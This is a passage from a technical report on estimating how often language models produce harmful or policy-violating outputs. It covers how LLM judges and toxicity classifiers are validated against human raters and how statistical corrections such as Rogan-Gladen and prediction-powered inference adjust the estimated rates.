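To compare classifiers across all thresholds, researchers often use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is the share of acceptable texts that the classifier flags (1 − specificity). In the first table, a threshold of 0.3 gives a sensitivity of 84 percent and a false positive rate of about 6 percent, while 0.7 gives 36 percent and 0.2 percent. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a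 randomly chosen acceptable text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every violation scores higher than every acceptable text.

An ROC curve is reliable only if the human labels are right and the labelled texts resemble the ones the classifier will score. It shows how well a classifier ranks texts, not whether its scores are probabilities. Perspective had an AUC of 0.899 on the election tweets, even though a tweet with a score of 0.7 had only a 20 percent chance of being toxic.

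The curve also doesn't reflect how rare violations are, so most flags from a classifier with a high AUC may still be wrong. *SEA-SafeguardBench* instead uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common violations are. Neither area is an estimate of a language model's violation rate.

Some classifiers have no threshold at which most of their flags are correct. Vidgen and colleagues also tested one such classifier, a hate-speech classifier by Davidson and others with an AUC of 0.745. Even its highest scores corresponded to less than a 40 percent chance that a tweet was hateful.

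### Judges that answer only yes or no

An LLM judge that returns only "yes" or "no" still applies a threshold, which depends on the model and its instructions. The researcher cannot see this threshold or adjust it directly. With a fixed prompt, such a judge is a single point on an ROC plot.

Some judges that appear to give only labels also compute probabilities that can serve as scores. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard model with an adjustable threshold on the probability that its first token is "unsafe". It argues that Qwen3Guard cannot offer this because Qwen3Guard writes its verdict as text. That seems too strong, since anyone can download Qwen3Guard's weights and read its token probabilities. *SEA-SafeguardBench* calculated scores from the probabilities of Qwen3Guard's "safe" and "unsafe" tokens, and Qwen3Guard ranked first among all the guards on responses. Such scores still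 need a calibration check.

Token probabilities are less useful when a judge reasons in writing before it answers. The reasoning usually determines the label, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1 by the time the judge writes it.

If a company hides the probabilities, a researcher can run the judge several times and use the share of "yes" answers as a score. Taking the majority label sets a threshold of 0.5 on that share. With ten runs, ties will be fairly common among borderline outputs, so "above 0.5" and "at least 0.5" could give noticeably different rates. An odd number of runs avoids ties. The share measures only how consistently the judge gives an answer, so a judge that outputs "yes" in all ten runs may still be wrong.

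## Checking the classifier against human raters

Researchers need human labels to tell whether a classifier's consistent answers are also correct. They collect a validation sample, a set of outputs that both the classifier and human raters label. How much they learn depends on which outputs they sample and how they question the raters.

### Drawing the sample

The outputs should come from the models under test, because a classifier that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Peng and colleagues found this with short stories, and Welbl and colleagues found it with strongly detoxified models. Accuracy can differ even between chatbots. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of LLM judges, one judge correctly judged 45 percent of a small Llama model's answers to plainly worded harmful requests and 58 percent of a larger Gemma model's.

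The sample also has to include outputs that the classifier did not flag, since those are the only place to find misses. A simple random sample is wasteful, though. If the classifier flags 4 percent of 10,000 outputs, a random 500 will contain only about 20 flags. It is more efficient to oversample the flagged outputs and then weight the results back to their true proportions:

| | All outputs | Labelled by raters | Violations found | Estimated violations in the group |
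|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 400 | 200 | 150 (75%) | 300 |
| **Not flagged** | 9,600 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 192 |

The estimated total is 492 violations, or 4.9 percent of the outputs. Ignoring the weights would wrongly give 156 of 500, or 31 percent. It would also put the classifier's sensitivity at 150 of 156, or 96 percent, when the weighted estimate is 300 of 492, or 61 percent.

The weak point in this design is the small number of violations, 6, that raters found among the unflagged outputs. If they had found 3, the estimated sensitivity would be 76 percent, and if they had found 12, it would be 44 percent. The unflagged group therefore needs a large share of the labels. When the classifier gives scores, the researcher can concentrate the labels on outputs just below the threshold, where misses are usually most common, as long as every band of scores gets some.

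Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) surveyed 17,280 Americans, who rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They sampled by Perspective score, drawing at least 5 percent of the comments from each tenth of the score range and favouring the bands where raters in a pilot had agreed least. Because the sample did not resemble ordinary traffic, they reported Perspective's accuracy for each band and warned that a single figure for the whole set would be misleading.

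### Collecting the ratings

One rating per output is rarely enough. In another pilot, Kumar and colleagues had ten people rate each of 200 comments and checked how many ratings it took for the share of raters who found a comment toxic to come within 10 percent of its final value. Two ratings were enough for 37 percent of the comments and five were enough for 78 percent, so they settled on five ratings per comment.

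In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) simulated decisions to allow or suppress an item based on a single rating. These decisions differed from the whole population's for 30 percent of items. Of the changes they tried, going from one rating per item to three helped them most in choosing a good judge.

Comparing two models reliably may take many more ratings per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tested how many are needed. On one measure, accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 for a dataset of chatbot conversations.

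Raters should see the same policy and context as the classifier, but not its verdict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) had 410 people label texts, some of them with a language model's suggestions on screen. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers graded a model against labels made with suggestions, its F1 on some categories was as much as 0.56 higher than against labels from people who had worked unaided. A company that asks its reviewers to "confirm" a classifier's flags is therefore likely to overestimate how well the classifier performs.

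### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement, the simplest way to compare two sets of labels, is the same calculation as accuracy and just as misleading when violations are rare. Suppose that raters find 25 violations in 1,000 outputs and the classifier flags 25 outputs, all of them the wrong ones:

| | Raters: violation | Raters: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier flags it** | 0 | 25 |
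| **Classifier does not flag it** | 25 | 950 |

The classifier and the raters agree on 95 percent of the outputs, yet every flag is wrong and the classifier misses every violation.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, which it works out by assuming that each labeller keeps their own rate of saying "violation":

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, two independent labellers would agree 95.1 percent of the time by chance (0.025 × 0.025 for "violation" plus 0.975 × 0.975 for "acceptable"). Observed agreement is slightly lower, so kappa is about −0.03. The classifier at the start of the report flagged 40 of 1,000 outputs and was right about 30 of them. Its observed agreement is 97 percent, chance agreement is 91.4 percent and kappa is 0.65.

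Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and scales on which a difference of one point should count less than a difference of four. For two labellers and a yes-or-no question, it is usually close to kappa. The same classifier and raters disagree on 3 percent of outputs. Of their 2,000 labels, 90 are "violation", so two labels picked at random would differ 8.6 percent of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.03/0.086, or 0.65 again.

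These statistics have the opposite weakness when nearly all the labels are the same. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had LLM judges decide whether 300 responses were refusals, in English and in five translations. The labels of one judge, Command-A, matched across languages 99.89 percent of the time, but its alpha was 0.00. A single label that differed from the other 1,799 would produce both figures. The low alpha therefore doesn't show that the judge is unreliable, but the high agreement doesn't show that it can recognise refusals either, because the responses included almost none.

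A validation report should therefore give the four counts and the weights. Readers can use the counts to calculate any of these statistics, as well as the sensitivity and specificity that a researcher needs to correct the rate.

### Two early checks of Perspective

The hand check of 200 texts in *RealToxicityPrompts* takes up one footnote, in which Gehman and colleagues compared three researchers' judgements with Perspective's scores:

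| | Pairwise agreement | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-written text** | 88% | 0.83 |
| **GPT-2 text** | 80% | 0.65 |

The correlation is Pearson's, which is 1 when two sets of numbers have a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship. On both measures, Perspective did worse on the machine-written text, which is what the researchers were using it to score. With 100 texts of each kind, the drop from 88 to 80 percent could be chance, but the drop in correlation is harder to attribute to chance.

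The footnote omits how many of the texts were toxic and whether Perspective's errors were mostly non-toxic texts it flagged or toxic texts it missed, so readers can't tell whether the published toxicity figures for GPT-2 are too high or too low. The three raters were also colleagues working on the same paper, so they probably shared an idea of toxicity that outsiders might not hold.

In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) studied toxic replies from chatbots. Three of them labelled 950 sentences, some of which were inputs to chatbots and the rest chatbot replies. Their labels agreed with Perspective's 92.9 percent of the time, and their agreement with each other had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 (a version of kappa for more than two raters). But measured against their majority vote, Perspective's precision was 0.53 and its recall 0.64, which means that nearly half of its flags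 were wrong and it missed more than a third of the toxic sentences.

If the 92.9 percent agreement also holds for the majority vote, these figures imply that the raters judged about 73 of the 950 sentences toxic and that Perspective flagged about 88, 47 of them correctly. A program that never flagged anything would have agreed with the raters on about 92 percent of the sentences, less than one percentage point below Perspective.

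Perspective's misses included "i don't know a single black person who is successful", which contains no rude words. Si and colleagues concluded that Perspective was accurate enough for their purposes. That is reasonable for the overall rate in this sample, where wrong flags and misses partly cancel. Perspective flagged 9.3 percent of the sample, and about 7.7 percent was toxic. The conclusion is much harder to defend for uses that depend on individual labels, such as picking out the sentences that provoke a toxic reply.

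They also compared Perspective with two other classifiers. ToxicBert agreed with Perspective on 96 percent of decisions, but its precision was only 0.43. A classifier built for dialogue agreed with Perspective on 79 percent, and had the highest precision of the three (0.78) but by far the lowest recall (0.27). Choosing the classifier that agreed most with Perspective would therefore have meant choosing the one with the lowest precision.

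### Disagreement between raters

There is often no single correct label for a text, although this section has so far treated the human labels as correct. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, all five raters gave the same rating, on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", to only 15 percent of the comments, almost all of which everyone found harmless. Ordinary text would produce more agreement, because the researchers deliberately picked contested comments. Five people can also easily differ by one step on a five-step scale, but 7.5 percent of the comments split the raters widely, with some calling a comment very toxic and others seeing nothing wrong.

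Some of this depends on who the raters are. With other traits held constant, the odds that a rater would call a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others, 1.48 times as high for people who had themselves been targets of toxic content, and 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important than for those to whom it was not. These ratios are a little larger than the ratios between the percentages of comments each group calls toxic. If one group calls 20 percent of comments toxic, a group with odds 1.64 times as high calls 29 percent toxic.

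Raters often disagreed with Perspective even when its scores were high. Of the comments it scored at 0.9 or above, the typical rater found only about half at least moderately toxic. For scores from 0.8 to 0.9, the share was 37 percent. Counting "slightly toxic" would have raised both figures. But among the 100 comments that Perspective overrated the most, the usual cause was again harmless swearing.

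The researcher has to turn five ratings into one label, and the rule can change the human-judged rate more than a change of classifier would. Suppose that five raters read 1,000 outputs:

| Raters who object | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outputs** | 850 | 80 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 10 |

If a majority of raters must object, 4 percent of the outputs count as violations. The rate is 7 percent if two objections are enough and 15 percent if one is enough.

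Majority voting protects the rate from careless raters, and Kumar and colleagues chose the median rating over the maximum because one outlier often decided the maximum. The drawback, which Piedras and colleagues raised, is that the outvoted minority may be the people under threat.

Counting an output as non-normative when any rater objects makes the rate depend on the size of the panel. If each rater mistakenly objects to 2 percent of acceptable outputs, a panel of five will raise at least one objection to about 10 percent of them, and a panel of ten to about 18 percent. The average share of raters who object, which is 5.9 percent in the example, would stay about the same with more raters.

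Nobody has a reliable way to tell raters' mistakes from sincere disagreement. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents more than 2.5 million safety ratings of only 1,340 chatbot conversations by a deliberately diverse group of people, but still lists this problem as unfinished work. Asking some raters to label the same texts again a few weeks later would help, since people are more likely to repeat a sincere judgment than a mistake.

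Part of the disagreement comes from the rating form. A rater who thinks both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable has to pick one if the form offers no other option. Guerdan and colleagues found in simulations that forcing this choice lowers the estimated share of toxic outputs compared with letting raters tick both. They recommend offering a "maybe" option with clear instructions for using it.

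The researchers also show that when a rating form is ambiguous, the same human answers can make either of two models look like the better judge. In a well-known set of online comments, raters could choose an answer that combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The researchers had five language models judge the comments and varied their assumption about how many of the raters who chose that answer would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed that none would, Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions matched the human ones 61 percent of the time and Mistral Small's 6 percent. When they assumed that 40 percent would, Sonnet's figure fell to 42 percent and Mistral Small's rose to 100 percent.

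For these reasons, a single human-judged rate often implies more precision than the ratings support. In the invented example, "4 percent by majority vote, 7 percent if two of five raters object, 15 percent if any does" is more informative than "4 percent". A reader who runs a children's service can use the 15 percent figure, and one who runs a forum for crime writers can use the 4 percent figure. If the definition concerns a particular group, the researcher should also recruit enough of its members to report their rate separately. Reporting several rates can complicate comparisons, because two models may rank differently under different rules, but readers should know when this happens.

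### An audit with accuracy near chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results for LLM judges than most studies do. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open models in five different ways. People scored 6,642 of the answers from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. The score measured willingness to help, so an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked.

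The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves, and paid labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled the other 4,272. The researchers rechecked 90 of the paid assignments and agreed with the paid labellers 95 percent of the time on whether an answer was harmful.

They then compared the labels with the verdicts of four published judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench project's classifier. They cut the data down to 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Many of the judges' results were close to that rate. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57 percent in one place and 53 percent in another.

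A better threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge's area under the ROC curve on answers from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than chance, to 0.64, depending on how the researchers phrased the request.

Taking a vote among the judges did not solve the problem either. On some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. When three judges mislabelled an answer, the fourth usually did too. If their mistakes were independent, the fourth judge's accuracy would have stayed near its average. The judges probably respond to the same surface features, such as a cooperative tone in an answer that contains nothing harmful.

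These errors can change the result of a comparison. In one case, a judge gave one way of phrasing requests the highest success rate, but that phrasing had the lowest rate after the researchers accounted for wrongly flagged outputs.

The audit's main limitation is how the researchers chose the answers. They first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, and had people label only the answers it flagged, because most of the rest were plain refusals and labelling those would have used up the budget. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the data. The audit provides little evidence about violations that judges miss, since nobody checked the answers StrongREJECT had passed. It also provides little evidence about ordinary outputs.

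For example, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of which are refusals that any judge would recognise. StrongREJECT flags the other 100, half of them wrongly, and a second judge labels 55 of those 100 correctly. The second judge's accuracy is 55 percent on the flagged answers, which are the ones in the audit, but 95.5 percent on all the answers. "Coin flip" fairly describes the judges' accuracy on the difficult cases, but not their overall accuracy.

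The researchers also appear to have swapped two percentages. They report the human labels as 1,437 harmful (78 percent) and 5,205 harmless (22 percent), but 1,437 is 22 percent of the 6,642 total. The counts are probably right, since the researchers also report fewer answers at each step towards the harmful end of the scale. If so, only about one in five of StrongREJECT's flags was correct, far from the "relatively balanced" split they describe.

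### Studies with high agreement

Other studies have checked their judges against people and found them reliable:

| Study | Sample | Agreement between judge and humans |
|---|---|---|
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) | 97 responses, two raters | 94.8%, kappa 0.90 |
| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) | 185 responses, one rater | kappa 0.86 |
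| *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) | 200 responses per language | about 94% |
| *Chain of Risk* (2026) | 80 examples | kappa 0.71 to 0.74 |

The first of these used Llama Guard 3, one of the judges that did badly in the audit. The sample included answers the judge had passed as well as ones it had flagged, so correct decisions on easy cases counted towards its score, and this result and the audit's can both be true.

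All four samples contained a large share of harmful responses, so percent agreement is more meaningful, but readers can learn little from it about a model that rarely misbehaves. In the Llama Guard check, all five errors were safe responses that the judge had called harmful. The reported kappa implies that about half of the 97 responses were safe, so the judge wrongly flagged roughly one safe response in ten. If 1 percent of a chatbot's everyday answers were harmful and the judge erred at the same rates, it would flag about 11 percent of all answers, and ten of every eleven flags would be wrong. Everyday answers are probably easier to recognise as safe, but a researcher would need to label some to find out.

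*Chain of Risk* also reports that its judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. Claims like this need a fair comparison. If five raters are each right 80 percent of the time, independently, any two of them will agree on 68 percent of texts. An equally good judge will agree with their majority vote on 77 percent, because the vote cancels out some of the raters' mistakes. The judge will therefore look better than a person.

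*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by holding out one rater at a time and comparing that person with the median of the others. It tests automated judges of code summaries, commit messages (programmers' notes on what they changed) and code readability, which the original studies had evaluated by agreement with a pooled human label. The best judge from each study scored below the held-out humans overall. Some judges had seemed to do better than people on the most disputed items, but the paper found that a human put in the judge's place could show the same apparent advantage. The paper studied software rather than toxicity, but the statistical effect does not depend on the subject.

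*Chain of Risk* averages over pairs of labellers instead of using a pooled label, so this objection does not apply to it. Its small sample is a bigger concern. For final responses, the correlation was 0.82 between judges and people and 0.78 between people, but 80 examples are too few to conclude much from that difference.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns the comparison into a formal test. A language model passes if it matches the rest of the panel about as well as a human member does, with some allowance for its lower cost. The paper recommends using experts as the human panel where possible. A model can pass by always agreeing with the majority, but the paper warns that on subjective tasks a minority's opinion may matter.

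### Consistency across criteria and languages

A judge that does well on one kind of harm may not do well on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave six LLM judges 300 responses to requests for advice or automated decisions, for example about credit scores or hiring, and 56 responses to requests involving violence, crime and similar harms. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response. For the English responses, alpha across the six judges was as follows for four of the questions, with percent agreement in brackets:

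| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Does it refuse?** | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| **Is it safe?** | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| **Is it helpful?** | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| **Is it culturally sensitive?** | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

On helpfulness, percent agreement was the same for both kinds of request, but alpha was four times as high for the violent requests, where the answers were more evenly split between yes and no. On the safety of advice, the judges agreed no better than chance, and much of their disagreement was about what counts as safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields, while other judges labelled most of it safe. A vote among the six judges would only have hidden that disagreement, but a clearer policy might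 have removed it.

The researchers also checked whether each judge gave the same label when the wording or language changed. Across English and five translations, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.80 on the safety of responses about violence and 0.46 on advice. In one case, it labeled a response safe in English and unsafe in Hindi because the Hindi version lacked warnings, although the English version had none either. Machine translation may have changed some responses enough to justify a different label, but it did not do so in this case.

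The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right or whether the consistent judges were accurate. All the responses also came from one model, GPT-4o mini. The study still gives researchers a reason to validate a judge separately for each kind of harm and each language they report. A team that has checked its judge only on English requests about violence does not know how many of the judge's flags on Hindi financial advice are wrong.

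## Correcting the rate for classifier errors

After raters label a validation sample, researchers can use the classifier's measured errors to correct the rate at which it flags outputs. The correction can be large when violations are rare. It can also be so uncertain that researchers would have learned more from the human labels alone.

### How errors distort a small rate

Let p be the human-judged rate, Se the classifier's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The flagged outputs consist of the violations that the classifier catches and the acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags, so the flagged rate, q, is:

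q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Suppose 1 percent of a model's outputs are violations and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. Among 10,000 outputs there are 100 violations, and the classifier catches 90 of them. It also flags 3 percent of the 9,900 acceptable outputs, which adds 297 wrong flags. The flagged rate is 3.87 percent, nearly four times the human-judged rate, and precision is 23 percent.

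If the developer then halves the number of violations, the right flags fall from 90 to 45, but the wrong flags stay at almost 300. The flagged rate drops by only 11 percent, so a large improvement in the model looks small.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, which uses an LLM to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1 percent and the LLM wrongly flags 0.1 percent of acceptable views, about half of its flags are wrong and the measured rate is nearly double the true one. Missing a tenth of the violations would lower the measured rate by much less. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to reduce wrong flags first, as long as sensitivity stays high enough.

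### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0087 / 0.87, which is 1 percent. The top of the fraction subtracts the 3 percentage points of flags that the classifier would raise even if the model never broke a rule. The bottom, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags violations and acceptable outputs at the same rate.

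The answer is only as good as the error rates that go into it. With the flagged rate fixed at 3.87 percent, different assumptions give:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 2.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | −0.2% |

An error of ten points in sensitivity hardly matters here, but an error of one point in specificity doubles the result or makes it negative. A negative rate usually means the researcher has underestimated specificity, though chance variation in the outputs can also cause it. Researchers often replace a negative result with zero, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the model never produces non-normative outputs.

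Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest normally report the uncorrected rate. They apply the correction when the share of acceptable content that the LLM flags reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the LLM's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect. In the running example, the LLM flags 3 percent of acceptable content and the measured rate is 3.87 percent, so the uncorrected rate would be badly misleading.

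### How many labels the correction needs

Pinning down a specificity of 0.97 to within half a percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 4,500 human-labelled acceptable outputs:

0.97 × 0.03 × (1.96 / 0.005)² ≈ 4,500

An error of half a percentage point in specificity still changes the corrected rate a lot. The rate would be 0.4 percent if specificity were 0.965 and 1.6 percent if it were 0.975.

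Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to LLM judges and give its approximate variance:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of outputs the classifier scored, m₁ the number of labelled violations and m₀ the number of labelled acceptable outputs. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

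Suppose the classifier scores 100,000 outputs and raters label a separate random sample of 5,000, of which 50 are violations. The three terms in the square brackets are then about 0.4, 0.2 and 5.8 millionths, and the interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 percent. The third term, which reflects uncertainty about specificity, makes up more than 90 percent of the variance, so scoring a million more outputs would barely narrow the interval.

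But the researcher could ignore the classifier and report that raters found 50 violations in 5,000 outputs. That gives an interval from about 0.7 to 1.3 percent, half as wide as the one that uses the classifier's 100,000 scores.

Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a classifier must be for the corrected rate to beat human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the classifier can score unlimited outputs, both must be above about 85 percent when half of the outputs are violations, and above about 99 percent when only 1 percent are.

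They also checked seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. None of the seven was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether the correction beats human labels depends on the task as well as the judge.

Lee and colleagues widen the interval slightly for small samples by adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the counts for both sensitivity and specificity. In simulations with 1,000 scored outputs and 200 human labels, their 95 percent intervals contained the true rate close to 95 percent of the time, whatever that rate was, while intervals around the uncorrected rate nearly always missed it.

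They recommend choosing how many acceptable outputs and how many violations to label, which can shorten the interval. This would help little in the running example, because the best mix is about 56 acceptable outputs per violation, and a random sample with 99 per violation does almost as well.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose a method that needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity. The researcher takes the flagged rate among all outputs and then corrects it by the classifier's average error on a random labelled subset:

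estimate = flagged rate among all outputs + average of (human label − classifier label) in the subset

Each label is 1 for a violation and 0 for an acceptable output. Suppose that the classifier flags 387 of 10,000 outputs and that raters label another 1,000:

| | Raters: violation | Raters: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier flags it** | 9 | 30 |
| **Classifier does not flag it** | 1 | 960 |

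The raters found 10 violations and the classifier flagged 39 outputs, so the classifier overcounted by 29 per 1,000, or 2.90 percentage points. Subtracting this from the uncorrected rate of 3.87 percent gives an estimate of 0.97 percent.

This estimate is right on average however bad the classifier is, as long as the labelled subset is a random sample of the kind of output being measured, though a bad classifier makes it less precise. When the classifier has scored a very large number of outputs, the estimate is more precise than one based on human labels alone if the differences between human and classifier labels vary less than the human labels do.

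When violations are rare, using the classifier reduces the variance of the estimate only if it makes fewer mistakes than there are violations. Here it made 31 mistakes and there were 10 violations, so the estimate has about three times the variance of one from human labels alone. The classifier at the start of the report made 30 mistakes on 1,000 outputs with 50 violations, so it would reduce the variance by more than a third, despite its lower sensitivity.

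*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the classifier counts:

estimate = human-judged rate in the subset + λ × (flagged rate among all outputs − flagged rate in the subset)

A weight of 0 leaves out the classifier, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the running example, the best weight is about 0.23, because a flagged output is about 23 percentage points more likely to be a violation than an unflagged one. The estimate becomes 1.00 + 0.23 × (3.87 − 3.90), or 0.99 percent.

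Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for all of these methods. Applied to the running example, with 100,000 scored outputs and 5,000 human labels, they give these 95 percent intervals:

| Method | Interval around 1 percent |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 0.28 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ± 0.57 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, original | ± 0.49 points |
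| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ± 0.25 points |

Only the tuned method improves on the human labels, by about as much as another 1,200 labels would. A better classifier would help much more. If its specificity were 0.999 instead of 0.97, the tuned method could reduce the variance by about 80 percent, making each human label worth about five.

Oversampling the flagged outputs would also help. With 2,500 flagged and 2,500 unflagged outputs, the weighted estimate would have an interval of about ± 0.14 points, though it would probably depend on only two or three violations among the unflagged outputs.

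Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that *PPI++* intervals reliably improve on those from human labels alone only when the number of labels is large, although *PPI++* describes them as always improving. The researcher has to estimate the best weight from the same human labels, and with too few of them, errors in the weight worsen the estimate more than the classifier improves it.

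One version of the correction uses half of the labels to estimate the weight, applies that weight to the other half, and then swaps the halves. For normally distributed data, this version beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the classifier and the raters is above 1/√(n/2 − 2), where n is the number of labels. The correlation in the running example is about 0.45, so 14 labels would seem to be enough.

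But labels of 0 and 1 are not normally distributed, especially when nearly all are 0. Mani and colleagues also derive an exact formula for any kind of data, which gives a break-even point of roughly 260 labels for this example. A researcher relying on the simpler rule would use the tuned method on samples that usually contained no violations.

Using all the labels both to choose the weight and to calculate the estimate also makes the usual confidence interval narrower than the one from human labels alone, even when the estimate is less accurate. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, such intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time.

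### Multiplying by precision

A common shortcut is to multiply the flagged rate by the classifier's precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses this shortcut to adjust the reported success rates of attacks on chatbots. In the running example, multiplying the flagged rate of 3.87 percent by the precision of 0.23 gives about 0.9 percent.

The method requires little labelling because people read only flagged outputs. Labelling about 430 of them would be enough to estimate precision to within four percentage points and the adjusted rate to within about 0.15 points, a narrower interval than any method in the table achieved with 5,000 labels.

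But this interval covers only the rate of violations that the classifier caught, not the rate of all violations. Multiplying by precision removes the wrong flags but doesn't add back the missed violations. The tenth that it missed may not matter much here. For the classifier at the start of the report, though, the shortcut gives 4 percent × 0.75, or 3 percent, when raters judged 5 percent of the outputs to be violations.

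A weighted estimate that also counts violations among the unflagged outputs would add the missing 0.1 points in the running example. Chen and colleagues show that, with labels from a random sample, this estimate is as precise as tuned prediction-powered inference when samples are large. But it requires someone to read unflagged outputs, which the shortcut was meant to avoid.

Precision also changes with the true violation rate. If the model improves and only 0.5 percent of its outputs are violations, the classifier's precision falls from 23 to 13 percent. A researcher who kept using the old precision would report a rate of 0.80 percent, although the classifier correctly flagged only 0.45 percent of outputs. The shortcut therefore needs a new estimate of precision for every model and version.

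### Tests with LLM judges

Chen and colleagues compared the corrections in simulations with 2,000 outputs, 1 to 10 percent of them labelled by people. Tuned prediction-powered inference typically gave intervals 35 to 55 percent narrower than those from the original method. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

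GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 then judged Chatbot Arena contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. For three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the uncorrected 90 percent intervals never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. Tuned intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it but were nearly useless because they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

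Each split used only 41 to 49 human labels. By the usual formula, those labels alone would give a 90 percent interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The test is therefore good evidence about which correction harms the estimate least when the judge is weak, but it does not show that using the judges reduced the human labelling needed. The simulations used only true rates of 10 percent or higher, so neither test covers the rare violations that developers usually report.

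Sometimes a company only needs to know whether the rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into a flagged rate, then lower it to allow for uncertainty about the judge. In the running example, a limit of 2 percent corresponds to a flagged rate of 4.74 percent. With 5,000 human labels, the cut-off falls to about 4.3 percent, and the model passes with a flagged rate of 3.87 percent. With 500 labels, the cut-off falls to about 3.4 percent and the same model fails.

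This test caps the chance of approving a model that is over the limit. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that versions of prediction-powered inference are better at approving models that deserve to pass, and say they accepted this disadvantage to show how good the judge is. They also found that every practical method did noticeably worse than one given the judge's exact error rates.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues try to close part of that gap in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (April 2026). Their method starts from maximum likelihood, which finds the values of p, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed labels and flags most probable. With large samples, maximum likelihood is as precise as tuned prediction-powered inference. They then restrict how good or bad the judge can be.

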